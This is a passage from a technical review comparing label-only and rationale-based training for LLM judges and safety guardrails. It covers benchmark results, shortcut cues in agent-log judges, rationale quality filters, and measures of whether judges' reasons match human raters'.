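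| Base model | Rationale, then label | Label only |
|---|---|---|
| Na: Llama 3.2 1B | 81.35 | 81.42 |
| Na: T5, 220 million parameters | 72.97 | 80.02 |
| Liu and colleagues: GuardReasoner 1B | 82.04 | 81.50 |
| Liu and colleagues: GuardReasoner 3B | 82.78 | 82.98 |
| Liu and colleagues: GuardReasoner 8B | 83.61 | 82.95 |

For every model except T5, the differences are under a point and go in both directions. Na gives little weight to the T5 result because a model of that type may do badly when it has to continue from its own imperfect text. A classifier with 395 million parameters, which reads the conversation but generates no text, scored 82.90 with about a hundredth of the computation.

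Na argues that the rationale mostly justifies a decision the guardrail has already made. When the guardrail wrote new rationales for the same inputs, its majority verdict changed on only 5% of them. That alone is weak evidence, since reasoning that does determine the verdict could also lead to the same verdict each time. In a more persuasive test, Na trained a simple classifier to read the verdict from the guardrail's internal state at the end of the rationale, then applied it to earlier states. The average confidence that the content was harmful was about 0.67 both near the start and at the end.

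Rationales may help more than these results suggest, because Na did not weight the verdict separately in the loss. Islam and colleagues had found that reasoning improved a guardrail only after they averaged the loss on the reasoning separately from the loss on the label.

The effect of rationales also varied by task, which the averages don't show. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, rationales improved the detection of refusals by 2.3, 1.1 and 2.1 points at the three model sizes. In detecting harmful requests, the guardrail trained on labels alone was about a point better at the two larger sizes. Each figure comes from a single run, so the consistency across sizes is more informative than any one number.

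Their own method trains on rationales but doesn't write them out in use. It gradually replaces the written rationale with a few internal steps, in which the model feeds its hidden state back in as the next input instead of producing a word. The resulting guardrails beat the label-only ones by 1.2 to 2.1 points and reached decisions 13 to 16 times faster than GuardReasoner. Some extra computation therefore seems to help, even when it doesn't produce readable text. *DT-Guard* (2026) similarly trains on reasoning and outputs only labels. Its 4-billion-parameter model beat several 8-billion-parameter guardrails, but comparing it with other guardrails can't isolate the effect of the reasoning.

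Rationales seem more useful when a guardrail has to combine several kinds of input. *OmniGuard* (2025) covers text, images, video and audio. Label-only training and training with reasoning both improved on the base model when a test used one medium. Compared with the base model on the three tests that mixed media, the model trained with reasoning improved on all three, while the label-only model was less accurate on two.

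Reasoning can also make a judge less useful in practice even when it raises average accuracy. A guardrail in a popular product can't block 10% of harmless requests, so developers care how much harmful content it catches while raising very few false alarms. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on the GuardReasoner data and ran it with and without reasoning. The model was more accurate overall with reasoning, but when they set the threshold to allow 1% false alarms, it caught 13.8% of harmful content with reasoning and 40.0% without.

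Reasoning pushed the model's confidence towards 0 or 1, even when the model was wrong. In one case, an untuned model gave a harmless input a 9% chance of being unsafe at the start of its reasoning and 99% at the end. No threshold can separate a mistake like that from a correct detection. The dementia models may have had the same problem.

Chegini and colleagues compared one model run with and without reasoning, rather than two training targets. On a set of questions about Covid-19 research, an untuned reasoning model caught 70.6% of unsupported answers with reasoning and 26.6% without it, at a 1% false-alarm rate. Simply averaging the scores from both modes raised the share caught to 79.2%.

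### Expert judgement that is hard to put into words

Some expert judgements come without reasons because a rating is far easier to give than to explain. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* deals with critiques of arguments in fields such as philosophy, decision theory and AI safety strategy. Experts had rated each critique but left few comments, so the researchers trained Qwen 3.6-27B on the ratings alone. The judge outputs a single digit from 0 to 9 without reasoning first.

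Like TRACT's loss, theirs penalises distant ratings more than nearby ones, but it does so by spreading the target over neighbouring digits in a bell curve:

$$q(k) \propto e^{-(k-s^*)^2/2\sigma^2}, \qquad L = -\sum_{k=0}^{9} q(k)\,\log p(k \mid x)$$

Here $s^*$ is the expert's rating on the ten-digit scale, $p$ is the probability the judge gives each digit, and $\sigma$ sets the width of the curve. With a rating of 7 and a width of 1, the target puts 40% on 7, 24% each on 6 and 8, and about 5% each on 5 and 9. The judge's final score is the average of the digits, weighted by their probabilities. Training on that average alone would be simpler, but a judge could then match a rating of 4.5 by putting half its probability on 0 and half on 9.

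The researchers split the data into training and test sets in five ways. Training reduced the error in ranking critiques every time, and closed about half the gap to Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model that reasoned before rating. Much of the improvement was on critiques that the experts considered worthless. In one test set, the untrained model rated 29% of the worthless critiques written by AI models, and 10% of those written by people, at least 0.9 out of 1. After training, it rated none of them that high.

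To test whether the judge had only learned to distrust the style of AI-written text, the researchers had the critiques rewritten and translated into Mandarin. Training still improved the judge on the rewritten critiques. On the translations, it made the judge worse in two of the five splits, possibly because the researchers stopped training too early. When they trained for longer on one split, with fewer critiques (262 instead of 343), they got much better results in both languages.

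| Ranking error on one split | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.1106 | 0.0980 |
| After 3 passes through the data | 0.0758 | 0.0835 |
| After 12 passes | 0.0532 | 0.0547 |

A few hundred ratings halved the error on this split. This shows that labels can be enough, but the researchers trained no judge on rationales, so it doesn't show that labels are better.

*LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (Gong, Li and Zhou, 2026) comes closer to a comparison. Models read short research pitches drawn from published articles, without the methods or results, and had to predict which of four tiers the journal belonged to. They were trained on about 2,100 to 5,600 pitches per field, each with a one-word label.

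The best label-only model scored between 55.0% and 85.5%, depending on the field, compared with 25% for guessing. In management, which the researchers studied most closely, the four label-only models scored 55.0% to 59.2%. A majority vote of journal editors and editorial board members scored 41.6%, and 11 leading AI models averaged 31.1%.

Gong and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train a model to reason before answering, but it scored only 40.3%. They argue that editors' standards are tacit, so a model learns them better from examples than by reasoning. That may be right, but the reasoning model differed from the others in its training method as well as its output. They did not fine-tune a model on written rationales, which would have been the direct comparison.

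The label-only models scored much lower outside the field they were trained on. GPT-4.1 scored 55.0% in management and averaged 37.9% in the other seven fields, while Qwen3-4B fell from 59.2% to 32.4%. When each pitch was shortened to a brief statement of the idea, GPT-4.1's score fell by about six points, but the smaller GPT-4.1-nano's fell from 57.5% to 33.3%. The smaller model had evidently relied on details in the longer pitches that weren't part of the core idea.

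### Surface cues in label-only judges

*Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) reports an extreme case of label-only judges relying on a surface cue. The judges read an AI agent's log and had to name the step where the run went wrong. In one log, the agent notes at step 7 that a book isn't in a drawer, then treats the book as found at step 8. A judge should catch this error by comparing the two steps.

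The logs came from ALFAgent, an agent that plays text-based household games. The benchmark's makers had inserted one error into each of 311 runs, and the procedure left the agent's reasoning blank at every later step. A judge could therefore find 99.7% of the errors without reading the reasoning, by picking the last step that contained any.

Xu and Gao fine-tuned each of two models twice on the labels. They then filled the blank steps with plausible reasoning about the task and left the error where it was.

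| Judge | Accuracy on original logs | Accuracy with blanks filled |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, untuned | 58.8% | 54.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, untuned | 57.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, untuned | 51.4% | 46.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, label-only training | 99.7% and 99.7% | 64.0% and 68.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, label-only training | 100.0% and 99.7% | 2.3% and 0.6% |

The fine-tuned judges lost between 31 and 99 points, while the untuned ones lost at most nine. Xu and Gao tested the fine-tuned judges on tasks outside the judges' training data, but the logs from those tasks had the same blanks. An ordinary held-out test would therefore have made both models look almost perfect.

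Rewording the error step did not expose the problem either. The two fine-tuned judges tested this way both still scored 99.6%. This makes the rewriting test on the conceptual reasoning judge less reassuring, because a judge can depend on a cue unrelated to wording. The post on that judge acknowledges that some superficial cues could survive a paraphrase.

Rationales might have helped, since a training rationale that contrasts step 7 with step 8 at least shows the judge the comparison it should make. But the judge could also use the blanks to choose a step and then write a plausible complaint about it, much as Na's guardrail seems to choose its verdict before it writes. Xu and Gao trained no judges on rationales, so their result is a reason for caution about training on labels alone, but it isn't evidence that training on rationales works better.

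### What seems to decide the outcome

The amount of working a task needs is probably the best guide. Zhu and colleagues tried to predict the gain from rationales using the accuracy of a label-only model, $A$, as a measure of how easy a task is. Their fitted line is roughly

$$\text{gain in accuracy} = 0.67 - 0.80\,A$$

The paper prints the slope as positive, but its discussion and plots show that it should be negative. With a negative slope, the line predicts a gain of 27 points where label-only training reaches 50%, no effect at about 84%, and a loss of 9 points at 95%.

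Those numbers are only a rough guide, because part of the slope comes from how the gain is calculated. The gain is the accuracy with rationales minus $A$, so a task with a high $A$ will tend to show a small gain or a loss whatever the reason. A task can also be hard without needing much reasoning. Predicting a journal's tier is hard for every model and editor, but reasoning did not help.

Whether reasoning helps also depends on whether the input contains the reasons for the label. In the tests on critiques, reasoning before judging reduced the ranking error of untuned Claude Opus 4.8 by 23% and that of untuned Qwen 3.6-27B by 8%. On journal tiers, GPT-5.5 scored 31.2% with extended reasoning and 32.3% without. Experts rarely write down their reasons in either case, but the flaw in a bad critique is usually in the text, where a capable model can find and describe it. A journal's decision also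 depends on methods and results, which the pitches left out, so asking a model to explain the label encourages it to make up reasons.

Of these conditions, the number of labels has the least certain effect. According to Yang and colleagues, Ross and colleagues showed in 2022 that self-rationalisation made models rely less on spurious cues when the fine-tuning dataset was small. Rationales may add little when labels are plentiful. Na's small classifier scored 81.43 with a quarter of the guardrail data, compared with 82.05 for a GuardReasoner model trained with rationales on all of it.

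But a judge with few labels doesn't always need rationales. The conceptual reasoning judge learned a great deal from 262 ratings, perhaps because a large model can already tell a good critique from a bad one and needs only a few examples of how experts use the scale. Rationales should help more when labels are few and a misleading cue predicts them well, as in the ALFAgent logs, because training on labels alone then doesn't favour the real check over the misleading cue.

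## Which properties of a rationale make it useful training data

A judge can learn different things from two rationales that reach the same correct label. For example, a filter that checks only the verdict would accept both "B names three animals, and the user asked for two" and "A is shorter and more elegant" as reasons to prefer A. The evidence that better reasons make better training data is weaker than one might expect, and much of it comes from models that solve problems rather than from judges.

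### True reasons

In *MuseCritic*, Zhuang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had experts check every training rationale for a judge that rates songs from 1 to 5 on qualities such as memorability. They gave Google's Gemini-3-Pro the audio of 2,199 songs with the human ratings, and it wrote a critique to match each set of ratings. Two people with musical expertise checked each critique against the song, and Gemini rewrote any that made unsupported claims.

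The researchers fine-tuned the judge to write critiques like these, then trained its scoring layer on critiques from different sources. In use, the judge reads its own critique, except in the version without critiques.

| Critiques used to train the scoring layer | Mean squared error | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| Gemini's, checked by experts | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| The judge's own, before fine-tuning | 0.75 | 0.50 |
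| The judge's own, after fine-tuning | 0.23 | 0.72 |

Training the scoring layer on the expert-checked critiques gave worse results than using no critiques. Zhuang and colleagues attribute this to differences between Gemini's writing and the judge's. Gemini's critiques also reflected the ratings it had seen, so the leak described earlier may have contributed. The fine-tuned judge's own critiques were mostly accurate too, with experts accepting 96 of 100 sampled, so accuracy can't explain much of the gap. The dementia rationales that a clinical expert rated highly also harmed training. Expert checking may still have helped the judge learn to write critiques, but no version was trained on unchecked critiques for comparison.

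A cleaner test would make some rationales false while keeping their labels unchanged. Several groups have done this with problem-solving models, but apparently nobody has done it with judges. In *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter model on school maths solutions that they had deliberately corrupted. They changed a number or an operation and carried the mistake through the later steps, sometimes restoring the correct final answer. In other solutions, they changed only the final answer.

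Solutions with wrong steps and the right answer did the least harm, while those with correct steps and a wrong answer did the most. The first type is the closest parallel to a label-aligned rationale with bad reasons. Averaged across all types of damage, accuracy fell from 43.6% with no damaged solutions to 13.8% when all were damaged. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers then raised accuracy to about 60%, whether none or all of the solutions had been damaged.

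Fine-tuning on eight nonsense examples, such as "The sum of 655 and 115 is 26", prepared a model for reinforcement learning better than fine-tuning on thousands of correct solutions. Final accuracy was 69.3% with the nonsense examples, 60.7% with the correct solutions and 35.0% with no fine-tuning. Misra and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mainly taught the model the format, and that the model found the method during reinforcement learning.

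Reinforcement learning may not correct flawed reasoning in a pairwise judge as easily as in a maths model. A judge that guesses between two responses earns the reward half the time, whatever reasons it gives, while a maths model seldom guesses the right number.

Problem-solving models can also learn from irrelevant or incorrect reasoning steps. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) trained models from scratch on steps that had nothing to do with the problems they accompanied. These models performed about as well as models trained on correct steps, and better on out-of-distribution tasks. *Position* (2025) describes question-answering models trained on correct answers, which did better when the accompanying steps were incorrect than when they were correct. Extra text can evidently improve answers without being true, but false reasons would still mislead anyone who reads a judge's explanation.

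### Scrambled reasons

*Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation* (2024) shuffled the words in rationales used to train three small question-answering models, which destroyed the argument but kept the vocabulary. Averaged over the models and three datasets, shuffling cut accuracy from 70% to 33% when the rationale came before the label, but only from 73% to 72% when it came after.

For a label-first judge, then, the quality of the argument may have little effect on the verdict, though it still affects the explanation.

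The amount and type of disorder also matter. *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025) found that deleting, inserting or reordering whole reasoning steps reduced accuracy far more than errors within the steps did. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) shuffled a tenth of the tokens in part of each maths solution. The model trained on these solutions had nearly the same accuracy as one trained on clean solutions, but none of its reasoning passed a formal check. Both studies used problem-solving models.

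### Reasons that fit the case

A rationale such as "Response A is clearer and more helpful" could accompany almost any pair of responses, so it teaches a judge little about the pair being judged. When Zhuang and colleagues gave their song judge critiques of other songs, its errors rose on all five qualities. The judge evidently used song-specific information in the critiques, but the test doesn't show which critiques are best to train on.

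Song, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Does Rationale Quality Matter?*, trained models to read Reddit posts and predict whether the user had depression. A larger model wrote ten rationales for each post from a depression forum, and GPT-4o rated how well each one linked the post to the symptoms in DSM-5, the American manual of psychiatric diagnosis. The researchers used the top-rated rationale for training.

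Selection raised accuracy in 26 of the paper's 27 combinations of writer, trained model and prompt, typically by two or three points. In the remaining combination, accuracy fell from 80.5% to 79.9%, although the paper reports an improvement in all 27. In a separate comparison, the best-rated rationales always gave the highest accuracy, and the worst-rated ones often gave the lowest.

However, the labels may have changed along with the rationales. Each rationale came with the writer's own verdict, and Song and colleagues trained on that verdict rather than the reference label. Of ten rationales for a depressed user's post, the ones that cite the most symptoms are probably the most likely to conclude that the user is depressed, so choosing them would correct some wrong labels.

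The training order makes this explanation more plausible. The verdict came before the rationale, and in the shuffling experiment even scrambled text in that position lowered performance by only about a point. A better-argued rationale in the same position seems unlikely to explain the nine-point gain in one combination by itself.

The improvement in the explanations is more convincing. Two experts with psychology degrees rated how well the models' explanations followed diagnostic standards, on a scale from 0 to 3. Selection raised Mistral 7B's average rating from 1.97 to 2.73. GPT-4o's ratings correlated with the experts' at 0.57 on this measure but only 0.33 on whether an explanation was grounded in the post. The filter is therefore better at finding explanations that follow diagnostic standards than explanations that are grounded in the post.

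A text that fits one case too closely can also do harm. In *Reliable to Expressive*, Lim, Choi and Kim (2026) wanted a safety judge that would follow any rubric it was given. They gave GPT-4.1 about 27,000 examples, each with a prompt, a response and a safe or unsafe label, and had it write a rubric for each. A rubric might ask whether the response disclosed personal information about a third party. They dropped rubrics that did not lead another judge to the same label.

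The judge receives the rubric as input and outputs only a verdict. But the rubric was label-conditioned, like many of the rationales discussed earlier. If GPT-4.1 knows that a response is unsafe because it leaks an address, it will probably ask about addresses, and that question alone hints at the verdict in a way that a general rubric does not.

Lim and colleagues trained three versions of a 12-billion-parameter judge and tested each on 520 responses under three differently worded rubrics.

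| Training data | Average accuracy | Gap between best and worst rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rubrics only | 92.4% | 1.44 points |
| Fixed and generated rubrics mixed from the start | 90.6% | 3.60 points |
| Fixed rubrics first, then more generated ones | 94.4% | 0.76 points |

The third version followed a curriculum. It trained on fixed rubrics alone for two passes, then raised the share of generated rubrics by ten percentage points per pass until it reached 80%. The last column shows the range (the highest accuracy minus the lowest), although the paper calls it variance. Careless mixing more than doubled this range, and the curriculum roughly halved it relative to fixed rubrics.

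On 520 responses, 0.76 points is four responses and 1.44 points is seven or eight, so the curriculum's gain in consistency depends on a few responses from one training run. The order of the data may also not fully explain the gain, because if every pass was the same size, generated rubrics made up 36% of the curriculum's training data but about half of the mixed data. Training on the smaller share in random order would separate the effect of order from the effect of share.

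### Reasons that move the verdict

A long rationale can contain one decisive point and a dozen that do nothing. Wang, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Are Rationales Necessary and Sufficient?*, tried to measure this for models that label news claims as real or fake and explain why. Their method, LonsRex, deletes one step $r_l$ from a rationale $r$ and measures the change in a model's confidence in the verdict $y$:

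$$\Delta_l = \log p(y \mid x, r) - \log p(y \mid x, r \text{ without } r_l)$$

Suppose a model gives A a 90% chance of winning the ocean pair after reading a full rationale. If deleting the step "B names three animals" lowers that to 60%, the step contributes $\log(0.9/0.6)$, or about 0.41. If deleting "A is elegantly worded" changes nothing, that step contributes zero.

Wang and colleagues call a rationale unnecessary if many of its steps contribute nothing, and insufficient if too few steps give real support. Even in rationales with correct verdicts, deleting a step made the model more confident for about 43% of steps. Only about 13% of these rationales contained a set of four or fewer steps that could nearly restore the model's full confidence on its own.

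LonsRex collected 316,000 labelled claims and had three Qwen models each write a rationale for every claim. Of the 948,000 rationales, 598,000 reached the right verdict and passed basic checks. LonsRex kept the 200,000 of these that scored best on two measures. One was based on how much each step contributed, and the other on which lines of checking recurred across the rationales for the same claim.

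The table shows accuracy averaged over four test sets. Every set of rationales contains only correct verdicts.

| Training data | Examples | Qwen3 4B | Qwen2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 316,000 | 58.3% | 52.2% |
| Every rationale with the right label | 598,000 | 75.8% | 77.4% |
| Rationales by Qwen3-32B | 202,000 | 78.8% | 78.0% |
| Rationales by Qwen3-Next-80B | 197,000 | 78.0% | 79.1% |
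| Rationales by Qwen3-235B | 200,000 | 76.0% | 73.3% |
| Rationales by gpt-oss-120b | 180,000 | 66.2% | 64.0% |
| Selected by LonsRex | 200,000 | 83.1% | 81.8% |

The LonsRex selection beat the full set, nearly three times its size, by 7.3 and 4.4 points on the two models. This is the best evidence here that a rationale needs more than a correct verdict to be useful training data. But some single-writer sets also beat the full set without any filter for necessary and sufficient reasons, so part of the gain may come from avoiding a large mixture with several rationales per claim. LonsRex beat the best single-writer set for each model by 4.3 and 2.7 points. A random sample of 200,000 from the full set would have been a better control.

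The scoring formula also doesn't match its description well. As printed, it gives a rationale a lower score when its three strongest steps are sufficient by themselves, although the aim was to find sufficient rationales. The second measure adds a negative number for each additional line of checking, so rationales with more of them tend to score lower, and the filter may have selected partly for brevity.

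A step can also influence the verdict without being true. In one example, the 4-billion-parameter LonsRex model correctly labelled an article about coral bleaching as real. The article described a current event that was approaching a record set in 2017, but the rationale referred to its "accurate statistics from 2016–2017". The rationale also presented its points as completed fact-checks, although the model could not look anything up.

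The label-only results are suspiciously poor. Both models scored below the 64.4% average they would have got by answering "real" every time. Wang and colleagues conclude that models can't reliably learn the task from labels alone, but guardrail models trained only on labels do well on similar yes-or-no decisions. The training claims came from about ten public collections, and the label-only models may have learned to recognise the collections' styles, much as the judges of agent logs relied on blank steps.

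### Length

A longer rationale lets a judge check more points, but each check is another chance to find a fault that isn't there. Wang and colleagues found that strong reasoning models checked more points and were more likely to label claims as fake. Suppose each check has a 5% chance of wrongly faulting a true claim, and one fault is enough for a verdict of "fake". A model that makes four independent checks would then reject 19% of true claims, and one that makes twenty would reject 64%.

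OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b showed this behaviour, and the models trained on its rationales performed worst of any in the table. Length may not be the only reason. If a writer calls too many claims fake, the verdict filter discards many of its rationales for real claims, leaving too large a share of fake claims in the training set even though every remaining label is correct.

Trivedi, Gulati and colleagues (2024), in *Self-rationalization improves LLM as a fine-grained judge*, argued that long rationales dilute the training signal from the score, as in the earlier loss calculation. Their judge, based on Llama 3.1 8B, scored 72% on RewardBench after fine-tuning on labels alone but about 68% after fine-tuning on rationales and labels. Neither they nor Wang and colleagues varied the length of rationales while keeping the content the same, so the best length for a judge's training rationale is still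 unknown.

### Learning from better and worse rationales

Like Mahan and colleagues, Trivedi and colleagues also trained their judge on examples to avoid, in a method they call Self-Rationalizing Evaluators:

1. Have the fine-tuned judge write ten rationales and scores for the same item.
2. Choose a judgement whose score matches the reference label.
3. Pair it with one whose score is at least two points away from the first.
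4. Use direct preference optimisation to favour the matching judgement.
5. Repeat with the improved judge.

If the reference score is 2, a judgement that gives a 2 can form a pair with one that gives a 5, but not with one that gives a 3. Nobody compares the reasons, so the rationale treated as better may come with a matching score only by luck.

After two rounds of training, on 5,000 items and then 500, the judge's accuracy on RewardBench rose from 68% to 76%. The same judge scored 74% when it gave verdicts without writing rationales, so most of the gain did not depend on writing them. Rationales mattered more for detailed scoring on BiGGen Bench, where the judge's correlation with human scores was 0.52 with them and 0.48 without.

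People preferred the new judge's rationales to those of the judge trained with plain fine-tuning 55% of the time. The rationales therefore improved only a little, although the verdicts improved a lot. The paper's headline figure of 62% is the average of this result and a 69% win rate over a different baseline.

Trivedi and colleagues also tried to select for quality directly. They had the judge rate its own judgements for correct scores and good reasons, then built pairs from those ratings. That version reached only 71%, because the judge tended to favour judgements that gave higher scores. Requiring a one-point gap between the paired scores gave 73%, compared with 75% for a two-point gap in the same tests. A clear difference in scores was a more useful signal than this judge's ratings of its own judgements, but a more capable rater might have done better.

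### Stronger writers

A stronger model should write better rationales, and *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques* (Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues, 2024) tested this most directly. Six models each critiqued every response in the same 5,000 preference pairs without seeing the labels. Scalar reward models then learned to score each response together with its critique. The table shows the reward models' accuracy on RewardBench's reasoning questions for four of the six critique writers.

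| Writer of the critiques | Llama 2 7B | Command 35B | Command R 35B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No critiques | 54.5% | 71.8% | 90.3% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 43.1% | 73.9% | 74.5% |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 66.5% | 79.1% | 84.5% |
| Command R+ | 69.9% | 81.4% | 72.8% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 75.0% | 85.3% | 87.1% |

Critiques from stronger writers helped the first two reward models more, and those from the weakest writer made the smaller model worse. Command R had already learned from a large amount of preference data, and every writer's critiques lowered its accuracy on these questions. The benefit also shrank with more data. With 200,000 pairs, a reward model without critiques did about as well as one that used Command R+'s critiques.

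The model that wrote the training critiques also wrote the critiques used in testing, so a reward model with GPT-4 Turbo's critiques could rely on GPT-4 Turbo's analysis of every new response. A judge that has to write its own rationales doesn't have that help, and for such judges the strongest writer is often not the best choice. In the news experiment, training on Qwen3-32B's rationales produced better models than training on those of the much larger Qwen3-235B. In Mahan and colleagues' experiment, a single round of training on GPT-4's rationales made an 8-billion-parameter judge worse than it was before training.

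## Correct verdicts with unsound reasons

A judge trained only to reach the right verdict could learn to write plausible justifications without learning to judge soundly.

On the ocean pair, such a judge might pick A because A is shorter, and say so. That explanation is truthful, but length is a bad reason. Or the judge might always pick the first response, then write that the user asked for two animals and B names three. That is a good reason, but it didn't produce the verdict, so the judge will still be wrong when the better response comes second. Comparing a judge's reasons with a trusted explanation can expose a bad reason, but it can't show whether a good one produced the verdict. Testing that usually means changing the input and checking whether the verdict changes.

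### Matching a judge's reasons against a reference

*R-Align* measures the quality of reasons with spurious correctness, the share of correct verdicts whose stated reasons fail to match a reference explanation. For each pair $i$, let $c_i$ be 1 if the verdict is correct and 0 if not, and let $m_i$ be 1 if the reasons match the reference and 0 if not. Then

$$\text{spurious correctness} = \frac{\sum_i c_i\,(1-m_i)}{\sum_i c_i}$$

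In the paper's example, a user froze during a presentation. Response A offers sympathy and puts its advice in a bulleted list, while response B explains the physiology of anxiety and recommends more practice. The reference explanation prefers A for its empathy. A judge that prefers A for its bullet points reaches the right verdict, but its reasons don't match the reference. If a judge gets 75 of 100 pairs right and its reasons match on 45 of those, the other 30 are spuriously correct, so its spurious correctness is 30/75, or 40%.

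These are some of the results on HelpSteer3:

| Judge | Correct verdicts | Spurious correctness | Correct verdicts with matching reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| RRM-32B | 74.7% | 59.0% | 30.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1% | 40.0% | 44.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 76.5% | 37.9% | 47.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, no extended reasoning | 75.9% | 24.9% | 57.0% |
| GPT-5, extended reasoning | 76.0% | 11.7% | 67.1% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 78.1% | 5.6% | 73.7% |

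RRM-32B, a specialised judge, and Qwen3-14B, a general-purpose model, pick the correct response almost equally often, but RRM-32B's reasons fail to match much more often. The gap also appears on RewardBench 2 (36.7% for RRM-32B against 20.1% for Qwen3-14B) and on PPE-Preference, a collection of human preferences (62.4% against 36.9%). Policies trained against the two judges also turned out very differently, despite the judges' similar accuracy.

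Lucky guesses alone can't account for RRM-32B's figure. It gets 25.3% of the pairs wrong, and an equal number of lucky guesses would make up only 34% of its correct verdicts. The other 25 percentage points must come from something else, such as a habit of citing style, or good reasons that the reference leaves out.

Training on verdicts alone can increase spurious correctness. *R-Align* trained Qwen3-14B with reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct verdicts. The model's accuracy on HelpSteer3 rose by 1.4 points, but its spurious correctness rose from 40.0% to 46.9%. On the other two datasets, spurious correctness rose by about nine points. The same training barely changed the smaller Qwen3-8B.

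The paper also argues that extended reasoning leads to better reasons. That holds for GPT-5, which scored 20.5% without extended reasoning, but DeepSeek-V3.2 did worse with it on all three datasets, reaching 29.5% on HelpSteer3.

### How many of the raters' reasons a judge recovers

Checking whether a rationale matches one overall explanation is a coarse test, since people often prefer a response for several reasons. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang and colleagues count these reasons separately. They took 1,000 HelpSteer3 comparisons, split evenly between general conversation, code, science and multilingual tasks. GPT-5 then broke each annotator's written justification into single points, dropped vague remarks such as general praise, and merged duplicates. The researchers kept comparisons with three to seven points and checked 93 cases by hand.

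A judge then lists its own reasons in order of importance. Another model scores how well each of them matches each human reason, from 0 to 1. Rationale consistency is the average share of human reasons that the judge recovers:

$$\text{rationale consistency} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{S_k}{|H_k|}$$

Here $|H_k|$ is the number of human reasons for comparison $k$, and $S_k$ is the highest total score possible from pairing the judge's reasons with human reasons, using each reason at most once.

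In the advertising example from the first section, o3 scores 3/4, or 0.75, and o3-mini scores 0. One item on o3's list was that A used the phrase "play in advance" but broke the length limit and left out the product name, while B omitted the phrase. It covers three of the experts' points but gets credit for only one, because otherwise a judge could score well by packing every possible complaint into one sentence. If o3 recovered one of five reasons on a second comparison, its average over the two would be (0.75 + 0.20)/2, or about 0.48.

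Wang and colleagues tested 19 leading models. The best, which included o3, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, recovered only about 40% of the human reasons. o3-mini was about as accurate as o3, but its rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. Gemini 3 Flash was close to Gemini 3 Pro in accuracy but well behind it in rationale consistency.

Wang and colleagues call this pattern "deceptive alignment", an unfortunate choice because in AI safety the term usually means that a model behaves well during training so that it can pursue other goals later. They mean only that a judge gives the right answer for the wrong reasons. Nothing in their measurements suggests that o3-mini was trying to mislead anyone.

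### How far to trust the two measures

In *R-Align*'s tests, Gemini-3-Pro wrote the reference explanations, graded whether other models' reasons matched them, and got the best score on all three datasets. For HelpSteer3, though, it based each reference on human reasons, merging three annotators' reviews into one explanation. Its instructions were to accept the annotators' findings as fact and to give objective errors more weight than taste.

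RewardBench 2 and PPE-Preference have no such reviews, so Gemini-3-Pro was shown which response won and wrote a reference explaining why. If it found no important difference, its prompt instructed it to justify the win by tone, brevity or formatting. These references are label-conditioned rationales and have the same weaknesses as those used for training. The grading prompt nevertheless describes every reference as written by a human expert.

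The PPE-Preference results suggest that this arrangement favoured Gemini-3-Pro. It picked the response people preferred on 62.7% of pairs, compared with 65.2% for Qwen3-14B, yet its spurious correctness was only 1.6%. A model that predicts people's choices less accurately than a much smaller one is unlikely to identify their reasons almost perfectly. The low figure more likely reflects Gemini-3-Pro's agreement with its own earlier explanations.

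Self-agreement can't be the only explanation, because GPT-5, from a different developer, scored 6.9% on the same data. *R-Align* acknowledges that a preference may have several valid justifications, but takes the low rates of strong models as a sign that this matters little in practice. The rates might also be low because strong models reason alike. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve judges and found that the best five agreed with one another more than with human annotators, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.46 among themselves and 0.28 with the annotators, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When one of the five was wrong, another was wrong on the same comparison 69% of the time.

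*R-Align* checked the grading against human judgments. Annotators decided whether Qwen3-14B's reasons matched the reference in 53 HelpSteer3 cases where its verdict was correct. Measured against their decisions, Gemini-3-Pro's F1 score was 0.90, which suggests about half a dozen disagreements. This is good evidence that Gemini-3-Pro can compare two explanations. But the annotators also used Gemini-3-Pro's references, so the check doesn't show that those references are complete. Nor does it cover the label-conditioned references or Gemini-3-Pro's grading of its own reasons. Grading also depends somewhat on which model does it, since the open model that agreed best with Gemini-3-Pro on HelpSteer3 had an F1 of only 0.84.

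Rationale consistency avoids most of this circularity, because people supply the reference reasons and a Qwen model does the matching. Replacing the Qwen model with DeepSeek-R1 hardly changed the scores. Wang and colleagues also built a second test from creative writing, with new annotators, and kept the 207 comparisons on which all three annotators agreed. The models ranked in much the same order on this test (rank correlation 0.85). Gemini 3 Pro was again among the best models on the HelpSteer3 test, where it had neither written the references nor graded the matches, so its good reasons in *R-Align* are probably not just an artefact.

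Even so, a score of 0.4 doesn't mean that 60% of a judge's reasons are bad, because the measure counts only the human reasons a judge recovers and ignores whatever else it lists. A judge with two matching reasons gets the same score whether its other three are invented faults or sensible extra points. The test also limits a judge to a fixed number of reasons, such as five, so where people gave seven, the highest possible score is 0.71. A fairer comparison than 1.0 would be the share of one expert's reasons that a second expert recovers, which could be estimated from HelpSteer3's several reviews per pair.

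Human reasons can be debatable as well. In the advertising example, the user asked for a "count limit 100". The experts read this as a character limit and faulted A for exceeding it. If the user meant words, A complies, since its four ads together contain about 65 words. A judge that applied a word limit would lose a quarter of the available score for a defensible interpretation.

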